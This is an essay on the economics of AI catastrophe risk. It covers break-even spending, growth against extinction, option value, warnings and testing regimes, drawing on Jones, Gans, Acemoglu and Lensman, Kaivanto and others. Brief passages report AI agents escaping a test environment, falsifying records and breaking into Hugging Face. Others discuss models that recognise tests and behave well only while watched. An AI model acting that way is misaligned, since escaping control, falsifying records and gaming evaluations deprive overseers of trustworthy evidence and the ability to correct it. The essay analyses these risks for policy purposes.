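In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than annual output per head in the United States, about $85,000, because the money protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of output.

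This is the most that eliminating the risk would be worth. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 a person, or $500 a year for twenty years. That is about 0.6% of output, or $170 billion a year for the United States, which has roughly 340 million people.

The break-even probabilities below use the same figures, with costs paid every year for twenty years and no discount for later payments.

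| Yearly cost of the precaution | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of output | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| 1% of output | 17% | 1.7% | 0.34% |
| 5% of output | 85% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

A precaution that costs 5% of output is worth taking only if the risk is high or the precaution is effective at reducing it. One that costs 0.1% of output is worth taking even when the risk is well below 1%, provided that it removes a tenth of that risk.

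The $10 million figure comes from small risks that people face separately, and it may not apply to a large risk that everybody shares. A family asked to pay $100,000 would soon have to cut back on necessities, which would make it less willing to pay for each further reduction in risk. On the other hand, people may fear dying together more than dying separately, because nobody would survive to raise the children or carry on what they had started.

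Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, when Americans gave up almost 4% of a year's output, mainly by limiting their own economic activity, to deal with a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated that avoiding a 0.44% death rate was worth 28% of output. He concedes that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Governments also had a daily count of Covid deaths, so people knew what they were giving up output to avoid, whereas with AI they would be giving it up before any such count existed.

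### How much to spend

Jones's full model replaces the single precaution with a choice of how much to spend. A typical person divides income between consumption now and reducing a one-off risk of extinction at the end of a period, ten years in the baseline. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done through consumption. This gives the rule

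*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the risk. The value of a person's remaining life, *v*, is about 180 times a year's consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a deliberately low η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so *s* is about 1.8%.

To find the best amount exactly, Jones assumes that spending *x* leaves a risk of

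δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

In this formula, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and e is the usual mathematical constant. α sets how quickly spending reduces the risk, and each dollar removes less than the one before. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is 50%, and spending a whole year's national output would eliminate half of the removable risk.

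With these values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share falls to 5.9%. More effective spending can also lower it, to 12.5% in one case, because society reaches a low risk sooner and can stop there. Including one future generation the same size as the present one raises the share to 29.5%.

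Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65.1% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, spending at least 1% was justified in 86.5%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that a real programme would be worthwhile.

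The baseline result also fails the simple test. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 a person at present levels. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. With all ten years counted, the baseline programme isn't worth starting, and spending 1% would be worthwhile in far fewer than two-thirds of the simulations.

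The simpler argument still holds, since it spreads the $100,000 over the years in which people would pay it. The correction mainly shows how much the result depends on the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, the United States would remove less than 1% of the removable risk by spending 0.1% of output a year for a decade, nearly $300 billion in total. That seems very pessimistic about early work in a neglected field, where basic testing and monitoring may achieve a lot for little money. Even under this assumption, some spending would be worthwhile if the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%.

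### Growth against extinction

The spending model assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and calculates how much to invest in making it safer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones had asked whether people should accept the technology at all if it raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone.

How much reducing the risk is worth depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An extra $1,000 matters far more to a poor person than to a billionaire. Economists describe this decline with a number, θ. If a person becomes ten times richer, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them when θ is 1 and a hundredth as much when θ is 2. Well-being rises ever more slowly as people get richer. It has no upper limit when θ is 1, but it approaches a ceiling when θ is higher.

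If *V₀* is the value of life without AI and *V₁* its value with AI, the gamble is worth taking when the risk is below 1 − *V₀*/*V₁*. The table shows this threshold for a simplified version of the problem. A year of life at today's standard is valued at 4.5 years of consumption, the figure implied by valuing a life with forty years left at 180 years of consumption. The table also assumes consumption would stay at its current level without AI.

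| AI multiplies consumption by | Highest acceptable risk, θ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, θ = 2 | θ = 2, and AI doubles remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 10% | 55% |
| 10 | 34% | 17% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 18% | 59% |

At θ = 2, raising consumption from ten to a thousand times today's level justifies only about one more percentage point of risk. A person who is already comfortable would gain little from more wealth compared with what they would lose by dying. Ordinary growth lowers the acceptable risk further. If consumption would double without advanced AI, the acceptable risk for a tenfold gain at θ = 2 falls from 17% to about 7%.

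Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. A person who already has everything money can buy still gains from another healthy decade. Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, since both the risk and the benefit are then measured in lives. Everyone alive today will otherwise die of other causes, so a 60-year-old might rationally accept a substantial danger for a good chance of living to 150.

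This is probably the best economic argument for moving fast, but it makes two assumptions. The first is that only people now alive count. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, while curing ageing mostly benefits people alive when the cure arrives. The second is that the cures require the dangerous technology. If narrower medical AI could deliver them, or if they could come ten years later with much less risk, the relevant comparison would be between ten years of delay and the extra danger.

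Jones also mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to endanger itself but too poor to spend enough on safety. Faster growth might then reduce the total danger by shortening this period. The argument works best for risks that persist year after year, such as nuclear war. It is weaker if the danger comes from a particular step in AI development, because reaching that step sooner leaves less time to prepare.

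### A much lower tolerance for risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a far more cautious conclusion. It compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with the much faster growth that might follow if AI did all economically valuable work. Growiec and Prettner argue that such growth also requires handing high-level decisions to AI, because human managers would otherwise slow everything down. The result would then be abundance if the AI is well aligned and extinction if it is misaligned.

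They find that if growth is 30% a year, future welfare is discounted at 3% a year and θ, a number describing human preferences, is 2, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than about one in 100,000. With θ = 1, the acceptable risk is 45%, roughly 40,000 times as high. They rightly call their results extremely sensitive to θ.

Much of the gap comes from a further assumption about consumption, which they measure as a multiple of a bare minimum at which life has no value. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At θ = 2, people would then already enjoy more than 99.99% of all the well-being they could ever have, so even unlimited wealth would be worth almost no risk. A year of life would also be worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Replacing that value with the 4.5 years that follow from Jones's figures, and changing nothing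 else, gives an acceptable risk of about 10%.

Their θ = 1 results have the opposite problem. With the same growth and discounting, they imply that society would accept certain extinction 42 years after AI takes over, because four decades of explosive growth would outweigh everything lost afterwards. Hardly anyone would accept that for their children. So neither set of results is a reliable guide to policy, though both studies support the narrower conclusion that the case for accepting a sizeable risk is weak if AI offers only wealth.

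Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at θ = 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They could accept so large a cut because their economy would be growing at 30% a year, which would make up for an eightfold cut in seven or eight years. The estimate is therefore of little use for deciding what a present-day treasury should spend.

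They respond to Jones's point about longer lives by arguing that AI might create new dangers as well as cures, and that the risk from misaligned AI is far greater than the other extinction risks AI could remove. The second argument does not really answer him. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are minor threats by comparison, but Jones is referring to protection from cancer, heart disease and old age, which kill nearly everyone.

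### Disasters short of extinction

Most of the harm AI might do is far smaller than extinction, and the same test applies to it. According to RAND's summary, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by RAND's Brian Jackson and David Frelinger (October 2025), works out what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI harms to justify the costs. Its scenarios are based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson later wrote in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that the losses in these scenarios ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more.

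Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the loss it might prevent. Suppose a monitoring scheme costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of an incident. For a $10 billion incident, the scheme breaks even if the yearly chance without it is 1%. The chance would have to be 10% for a $1 billion incident and 100% for a $100 million incident.

Smaller incidents can happen more than once a year, however, and then the expected number of incidents replaces the probability. Twenty incidents costing $50 million each do the same damage as one costing $1 billion. Jackson expects a steady stream of these smaller incidents. He relies on Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some failures are unavoidable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how small faults will combine. If Jackson is right, a country should judge AI by its benefits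 minus the cost of the accidents.

Insurers and regulators can assess this part of the case for precaution without an opinion about extinction, because they can count incidents, estimate their costs and correct the estimates every year. The argument mostly supports modest measures, such as monitoring, backups and emergency plans, and would rarely justify halting a training run.

Preventing incidents lowers their probability, *p*, while responding well lowers the loss they cause, *L*, and a government can fund whichever is cheaper. For example, a hospital with paper records and trained staff loses less when its AI system fails. But if people can no longer correct or stop a system, there may be no effective response. In that case, money spent on prevention is worth much more than the same amount spent on recovery.

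### Whether anyone knows the probability

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Growiec and Prettner collected many of them.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | 0% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site (February 2025) | about 8% by 2100 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% by 2100 |
| Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, heads of AI companies | about 10–25% |
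| Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, AI researchers | about 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, writers on AI risk | almost 100% |

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the averages were above 10%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

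There is no track record for judging these figures. A weather forecaster who says 30% on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about thirty of them, but nobody can do the same for human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that AI models drafted and researchers checked, explains that even a perfect record on other questions wouldn't show that the figures are reliable, because a person may be good at predicting next year's test scores and bad at predicting events decades away. AI researchers have no training in forecasting, and skilled forecasters often lack technical knowledge of AI. In an analysis of 95 past predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, experts did no better than laypeople.

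Estimates of the risk are biased in both directions. People who believe that AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety and be asked about it. On Metaculus, by contrast, a forecaster loses nothing by predicting survival, because points won't matter if everyone is dead. Growiec and Prettner also mention a survey by Severin Field, who found two camps among AI experts: those who see AI as a controllable tool and give low probabilities of catastrophe, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give high ones. The disagreement came partly from differences in how familiar the experts were with basic safety arguments.

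Even if a government accepts critics' conclusion that numbers this uncertain should not guide policy, it will still allow or restrict the model, and its choice will imply a view about the risk. The break-even test doesn't require a precise estimate, only a judgment about whether the probability is above or below a threshold. For a precaution that costs 0.1% of output and removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.17%, and nearly everyone in the table except LeCun is above that. If the same reduction in risk costs 5% of output, the threshold is 8.5%, close to the Metaculus and Ord estimates, so disagreement about the probability matters a great deal for costly precautions.

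Averaging experts' estimates gives the highest ones a strong influence on the result. An official who gives equal weight to one expert's estimate of 0.1% and another's of 10% ends up at about 5%. Equal weighting is correct if both experts deserve the same trust.

A high estimate of the risk also does not by itself justify a particular policy. People who think disaster is almost certain usually believe that alignment is extremely hard, so ordinary testing may remove very little of the risk. An optimist who puts the risk at 2% and thinks good tests would halve it should value those tests slightly more than a pessimist who puts the risk at 90% and thinks they would remove a hundredth of it. The tests would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point on the optimist's estimates and by 0.9 on the pessimist's.

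### Tiny chances of vast losses

If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify any sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary stranger who asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can raise the promised reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of your wallet. Critics of AI regulation think appeals to extinction rely on the same trick.

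The objection is serious for arguments that count everyone who might ever live. Suppose extinction would prevent a hundred billion billion future lives. Reducing its probability by one in a billion would then save a hundred billion lives on average, more than ten times the number of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accept that this reasoning goes too far. They discuss *longtermism*, roughly the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now, and say democratic governments can't base catastrophe policy on an argument that demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They argue that governments don't need such an argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention.

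Counting only present lives limits *L*. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is worth $3.4 million, about the cost of a small research project, and eliminating a one-in-a-million chance is worth $3.4 billion. A tiny probability therefore can't justify unlimited spending. The large sums in Jones's work come from a risk of 1%, which is not tiny. Engineers design dams for much rarer floods, and Jones said in Quality Digest that "even if the probability is 1%, we're willing to take actions".

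The ceiling doesn't fully remove the problem. Suppose the United States spent $10 billion a year for ten years on research into trustworthy AI. Against a 1% risk to every American life, the programme would break even if it removed about 0.3% of that risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.997%. No evaluator could detect so small a change, so supporters of a useless programme could claim it as easily as supporters of a good one. When the stakes are this high, almost any proposal can appear to break even. Officials then have to compare proposals with one another and ask for evidence that each makes a measurable difference, for example by catching more misbehaviour in tests.

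They should also ask what the probability is based on. The stranger in the story offers no reason to believe him. By contrast, AI agents have already broken out of a test environment and falsified records, and there is a plausible account of how more capable systems could do worse. This does not establish 1% or any other figure, but it distinguishes the risk from an invented one. A state that took every imaginable catastrophe seriously would also have to consider those that restraint might cause, such as a pandemic that a delayed AI system would have stopped. At that level of speculation, the arguments for and against restraint could cancel out.

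### When the costs of error are unequal

A less extreme argument is that governments should prepare for powerful AI to arrive soon because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If such systems arrive in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards and governments may rush out bad rules. If they don't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared early still has its testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring systems, which are useful anyway.

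The comparison works because it considers cheap, useful preparations. Other precautions have greater drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that heavy compliance rules favour large companies over start-ups, that barriers to open-source development concentrate power in a few laboratories, and that restrictions can severely weaken AI tools used for defence. Some research never happens, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. They also warn that the argument can justify almost any level of spending, because supporters can cite the same catastrophe to defend each additional measure.

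Under the break-even test, a safety measure is worth funding only if it prevents more expected loss than it costs. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, and each $1 billion spent on safety halves the remaining risk. The first billion prevents $5 billion of expected losses, the second $2.5 billion and the third $1.25 billion. The fourth would prevent only about $0.6 billion, so a sensible government would stop after three, even though the potential loss is still 10,000 times the price of each measure.

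Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or in 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models. This is sound advice for budgets, because a state can divide its money among many measures. It helps less with the hardest decisions. If a model sometimes works around its instructions, a regulator must either allow the company to release it or block the release.

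## Acting now or waiting for evidence

The break-even test treats each decision as final, but a government can later restrict a model it allowed or allow one it blocked. Officials can therefore also ask whether to decide now or wait for more evidence. The release usually goes ahead while they wait, so waiting makes sense only if a warning is likely to come in time for people to act on it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

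*Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The idea comes from conservation. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should build on a wilderness, since it can build later but can't restore the wilderness. Suppose that building in a valley would earn a profit of 10, and that the untouched valley has a 30% chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing. If the owner must decide now, building is better, because the untouched valley is worth only 9 on average. But if a survey next year will reveal the valley's true value, the owner can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 30 and build if it isn't. That plan is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 on average, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The option to wait is worth 6, the difference between this and the profit from building now.

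The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result in 1974 and named it the *irreversibility effect*. A planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible project too often.

Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, favours restraint on AI if releasing a model is hard to reverse, like building in a valley. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a state that holds a model back can allow its release later. But restraint can also be hard to reverse. Companies can't recover what they have spent on compliance, patients may die before a delayed treatment arrives, and legislatures are rarely quick to repeal rules. Waiting to regulate keeps open the option of avoiding a needless rule. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about which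 one that is.

Greater uncertainty doesn't automatically justify greater restraint. Kaivanto describes work from 2000 by Christian Gollier and colleagues on harmful substances that build up over time. They identified conditions under which more scientific uncertainty calls for tighter early limits. One is that people's *prudence*, their tendency to save more when the future is less certain, is at least twice as strong as their dislike of risk.

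### How good the warning has to be

Suppose that acting now costs 2 and completely removes a danger. The danger is real with a probability of 5%, and would then cause a loss of 100. If the government waits and the danger is real, a warning comes in time with probability *q*, and acting at that point costs 4. Without a timely warning, society suffers the full loss. The average cost of waiting is

0.05 × (4*q* + 100(1 − *q*))

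The expected loss from waiting is 5 if warnings never come in time and 0.2 if they always do. It equals the loss from acting now, which is 2, when *q*, the chance of a timely warning, is 0.625, so waiting is better only if *q* is higher than that.

The precaution passes the break-even test, since it prevents an average loss of 5 for a cost of 2. Waiting can still be better because the danger isn't real in 95% of cases, and in those cases a government that waits pays nothing. If the danger is more likely, this saving matters less and the warnings have to be better to justify waiting.

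| Probability that the danger is real | Chance of a timely warning needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| 2% | above 0% |
| 5% | above 62.5% |
| 10% | above 83% |
| 20% | above 94% |

Early action often removes only part of the danger. Suppose it removes half, and the government can still respond to a later warning about the rest. At a 5% probability, waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is above about 21%. At the same probability, if early action removes less than 40% of the danger, waiting is better even with no chance of a warning, because the precaution costs more than the expected harm it prevents.

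Acting after a warning can also fail to prevent the whole loss. If it prevents only half, a warned society still loses 50 on top of the 4 it spends. The average loss from waiting is then at least 2.7, so acting now is better even if a warning is certain. People who expect loss of control worry about this case.

A visible sign leads to a timely warning only if somebody notices it, understands it, passes it to a person with authority, and persuades that person to act. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only about 66% of the time, which is barely enough to justify waiting in the example. At OpenAI, staff noticed some of the agents' activity in May, but a later step failed.

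### When evidence comes with time

Formal models of AI policy reach opposite conclusions largely because they assume that evidence arrives in different ways. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes simply with the passing of time. Their economy has many industries, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. An industry should switch when

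this year's gain > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that the industry would then be unable to stop using the technology.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half the industries would be stuck with the new technology, and the damage in an industry would be one to five times its output. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. Faster progress slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little. They show that faster progress instead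 speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, so the result applies only to severe harms.

Two other assumptions favour delay. The first is that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, although real AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers and from investors who expect customers. The second is that the two technologies start out equally good, so an industry gains nothing at first by switching. With the example's numbers, the formula implies that no industry should switch for about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. If the new technology were more than 25% better from the start, some industries should adopt it immediately.

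The model also offers little support for a short pause. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On the example's numbers, six months without a disaster would lower the probability of disaster only from 20% to 19.6%, and ten years would lower it to about 13%. The signatories wanted to use the pause to write safety rules, which is a better reason to pause than waiting for evidence.

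The case for some regulation is more robust than these dates. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt the technology too early, whatever the ideal pace is. In the example, they finish adopting it one to two decades earlier than they would under the best plan.

### When evidence comes with use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms come to light only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes them easier to spot. His model has two periods. In each, full use brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm during the first period equals the share of society using the technology.

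Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow the technology if the probability of harm were below 25%. If people can stop using it once they discover the harm, the limit rises to

(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in his model give a plus.) With these numbers the limit is about 39%. A regulator who puts the probability at 35% expects to lose 0.4 in the first period but to gain 0.585 in the second, by continuing only if the technology proves safe.

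Learning makes less difference if adoption can't be reversed. In that case, under Gans's payoffs, a regulator who puts the probability of harm at 20% should start with about 69% of full use instead of allowing everything at once. A regulator who puts it at 28% should start with about 42%, but would allow nothing if learning weren't possible. Gans also compares learning from use with laboratory testing, which can reveal harm before anyone adopts the technology.

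| How regulators learn | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

The comparison is with a world in which regulators learn nothing, and an optimist is someone who would allow AI in that world.

A laboratory test can show whether a program gives wrong medical advice, but not how a generation of students will respond to AI tutors. Gans has this second kind of harm in mind, along with job losses, misinformation and threats to computer security, and he makes a good case that a long delay would teach regulators little about them.

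His argument is much weaker for catastrophes. In the two-period model, learning can never quite double the acceptable probability of damage, however useful the information. If the damage is a hundred times the benefit, that probability rises only from 1% to just under 2%. In the reversible case, society survives the first period and then stops, which loss of control would prevent.

Small trials are a compromise between acting now and waiting for evidence. *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), an economist's commentary in the Oman Observer, recommends more of them, along with reforms that make AI easier to abandon. It gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both brought large benefits, and governments banned them only after leaded petrol had caused lead poisoning and Freon had damaged the ozone layer. The commentary suggests that social media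 would be harder to correct because the platforms are now everywhere.

### Requiring a test before release

Economists usually propose a tax on activities that harm third parties. If a developer has to pay for all the damage its model does, it should release the model only when the benefits exceed the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), shows that this approach fails when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a release would earn $300 million but might cause $10 billion of damage. A regulator who puts the chance of damage at 10% expects a loss of $1 billion and wants to stop the release. A developer who puts it at 1% expects to pay $100 million and goes ahead.

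The regulator could instead charge for expected damage in advance and add a correction for the developer's optimism. But then it would have to know what the developer believes, and every developer would claim to be worried because optimists would pay more. Payment after the fact has another weakness because a company can't pay more than it owns.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages. In the first, the regulator lets the developer release the model at once if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, the developer must test the model on a limited number of users. The limit is higher when the results would be more useful later, and lower when each extra user adds more expected harm. In the second stage, the regulator reviews the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator never needs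 to know what the developer believes, because the same limit applies to optimists and pessimists.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The two-stage rule still lets developers learn by releasing products, but it limits how many people share the risk while they do. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about the dangers before a wider release.

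The rule favours caution because the economists judge every outcome by society's beliefs and assume that developers are too optimistic. If the regulator is wrong instead, the rule causes needless delay. The rule also depends on being able to withdraw the model. When release is irreversible, it becomes a single choice between allowing and forbidding release. But the economists represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any reason to learn. A state could still gain from blocking an irreversible release and studying the model in a laboratory.

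### When to let the tests decide

Kaivanto sorts decisions like traffic lights. In the red zone, the state should restrict a technology whatever the current tests show. In the green zone, it should allow it whatever they show. In the amber zone, it should wait, monitor and let the evidence decide. The zone depends on how well the tests separate dangerous systems from safe ones and on this ratio:

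(probability safe × extra cost of a false alarm) / (probability dangerous × extra cost of a missed hazard)

A low ratio points towards red and a high one towards green. The table applies his formula to the earlier example, with a 5% chance of danger and a loss of 100. It shows how often a regulator should restrict models when restriction causes a loss of 2 and when it causes a loss of 20. With good tests, the average scores of safe and dangerous models are two standard deviations apart, so the scores overlap only moderately. With poor tests, the averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the scores overlap almost completely.

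| Cost of restriction | Quality of tests | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models restricted | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Good | 30% | 93% | Amber |
| 2 | Poor | nearly all | nearly all | Red |
| 20 | Good | 4% | 59% | Amber |
| 20 | Poor | nearly none | nearly none | Green |

Kaivanto finds that weak tests make the amber zone smaller, even though weak science may seem like a reason to wait. If the tests reveal almost nothing, the decision should depend on how bad each of the two errors would be. This may help explain why the AI debate is so polarised. People who distrust the tests can rely only on their own view of how bad the errors would be, so some want to stop the technology and others want no restrictions at all.

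The prospect of better tests gives a state more reason to restrict advanced AI now, because permitting an irreversible harm would remove the chance to decide later with better evidence. This reason does not apply if nobody expects the tests to improve.

Kaivanto supports *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies try out products under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. These limits keep the possible damage small enough for an amber policy. But he thinks his argument doesn't extend to general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses and the harm an error could do in each. Guerreiro and colleagues don't make this exception. Kaivanto's objection isn't decisive, because limiting the number of users caps many harms even if nobody can list them. The harder problem is that an agent may act outside the test, as the July attack showed.

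### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs and about thirty governments support, calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers face it because AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, before much research on the risks exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared and make some risks impossible to reduce.

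Some people in the policy debate want evidence before the state acts. Thierer takes this position in his case for permissionless innovation. A milder commentary in Oman Observer accepts that a pause may be advisable but says fears about AI should rest on more than speculation. The concern is reasonable, because a rule that targets the wrong harm uses money and attention that a better-targeted rule needs.

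Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence can lead governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used similar language to delay regulation. They think a government that wants evidence-based policy should begin with rules that produce evidence.

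This reply is persuasive in the case of misalignment, because companies hold most of the transcripts and training records and have little reason to publish findings that could delay their products. Governments could therefore start by requiring developers to keep records, report incidents and admit outside investigators, and they could do so without assuming that the technology is dangerous.

The waiting example shows what such rules could be worth. If the chance of a timely warning is 50%, waiting costs 2.6 on average and acting now costs 2. If monitoring costs 0.3 and raises that chance to 90%, waiting with monitoring costs an average of 0.98 in total, less than half as much as either alternative. Monitoring would waste money, though, if nobody read the reports or the state had no power to act on them.

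The two sides also need to agree on how much evidence is enough. Many scientists accept a finding only if chance alone would produce a result at least as striking less than 5% of the time, whatever the consequences of being wrong. Kaivanto argues that this convention suits science better than policy, where the standard should depend on how much harm each error would do. He calls the precautionary principle a patch for this mismatch. A regulator may reasonably block a dangerous release on evidence that falls short of the scientific standard, and may ask for stronger evidence before imposing an expensive rule against a minor harm.

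### The pace of law

Waiting for evidence is less valuable when legislation is slow, because a warning is only timely if the state can respond before the harm occurs. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties were to apply later, and as passed it gave member states until August 2026 to open their AI sandboxes. ChatGPT appeared while the bill was under negotiation, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

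AI capabilities grow much faster than legislatures act. METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete, mostly in software, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would grow nearly fiftyfold in the time the AI Act took to go from proposal to law. These tasks are tidier than most real work, so agents would not necessarily become fifty times as useful or as dangerous. But if a legislature starts work only after a warning, the models will probably be very different by the time it finishes.

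Progress can also look slow for a while. In June 2024, the Oman Observer commentary noted that no system significantly more powerful than GPT-4 had been released in the fifteen months since the call for a pause. A reader could reasonably have concluded that there was plenty of time. Less than two years later, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, and three months after that, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

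Suppose that the gap between the first clear warning and irreversible harm is equally likely to be any length up to five years. A law that takes three years would arrive in time in 40% of cases, well below the 62.5% needed to make waiting worthwhile in the example. An agency that already had the legal power to act and needed six months to use it would act in time in 90% of cases. So a state that wants to wait has a strong reason to decide in advance who may act and on what evidence. Rules set in advance can become outdated, as the original AI Act proposal did, so they work best when they refer to what a model can do and let an agency update the tests.

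### Whether a clean result can be trusted

The case for waiting depends on safe and dangerous models eventually producing different evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman, as well as Gans, treat the absence of bad news as evidence of safety. That may be wrong for an AI model that can recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous and that a test catches 80% of those without ever failing a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, and one that passes has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If all the dangerous models recognise it, every model passes and the regulator learns nothing, because the chance that any one of them is dangerous is still 5%.

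Failed tests are usually more informative than passed ones, but they can also mislead. The Mythos 5 break-in suggests that a model may behave worse in a test than it would if it knew the stakes were real. A regulator who treated every failure in a simulation as proof of danger would raise some false alarms.

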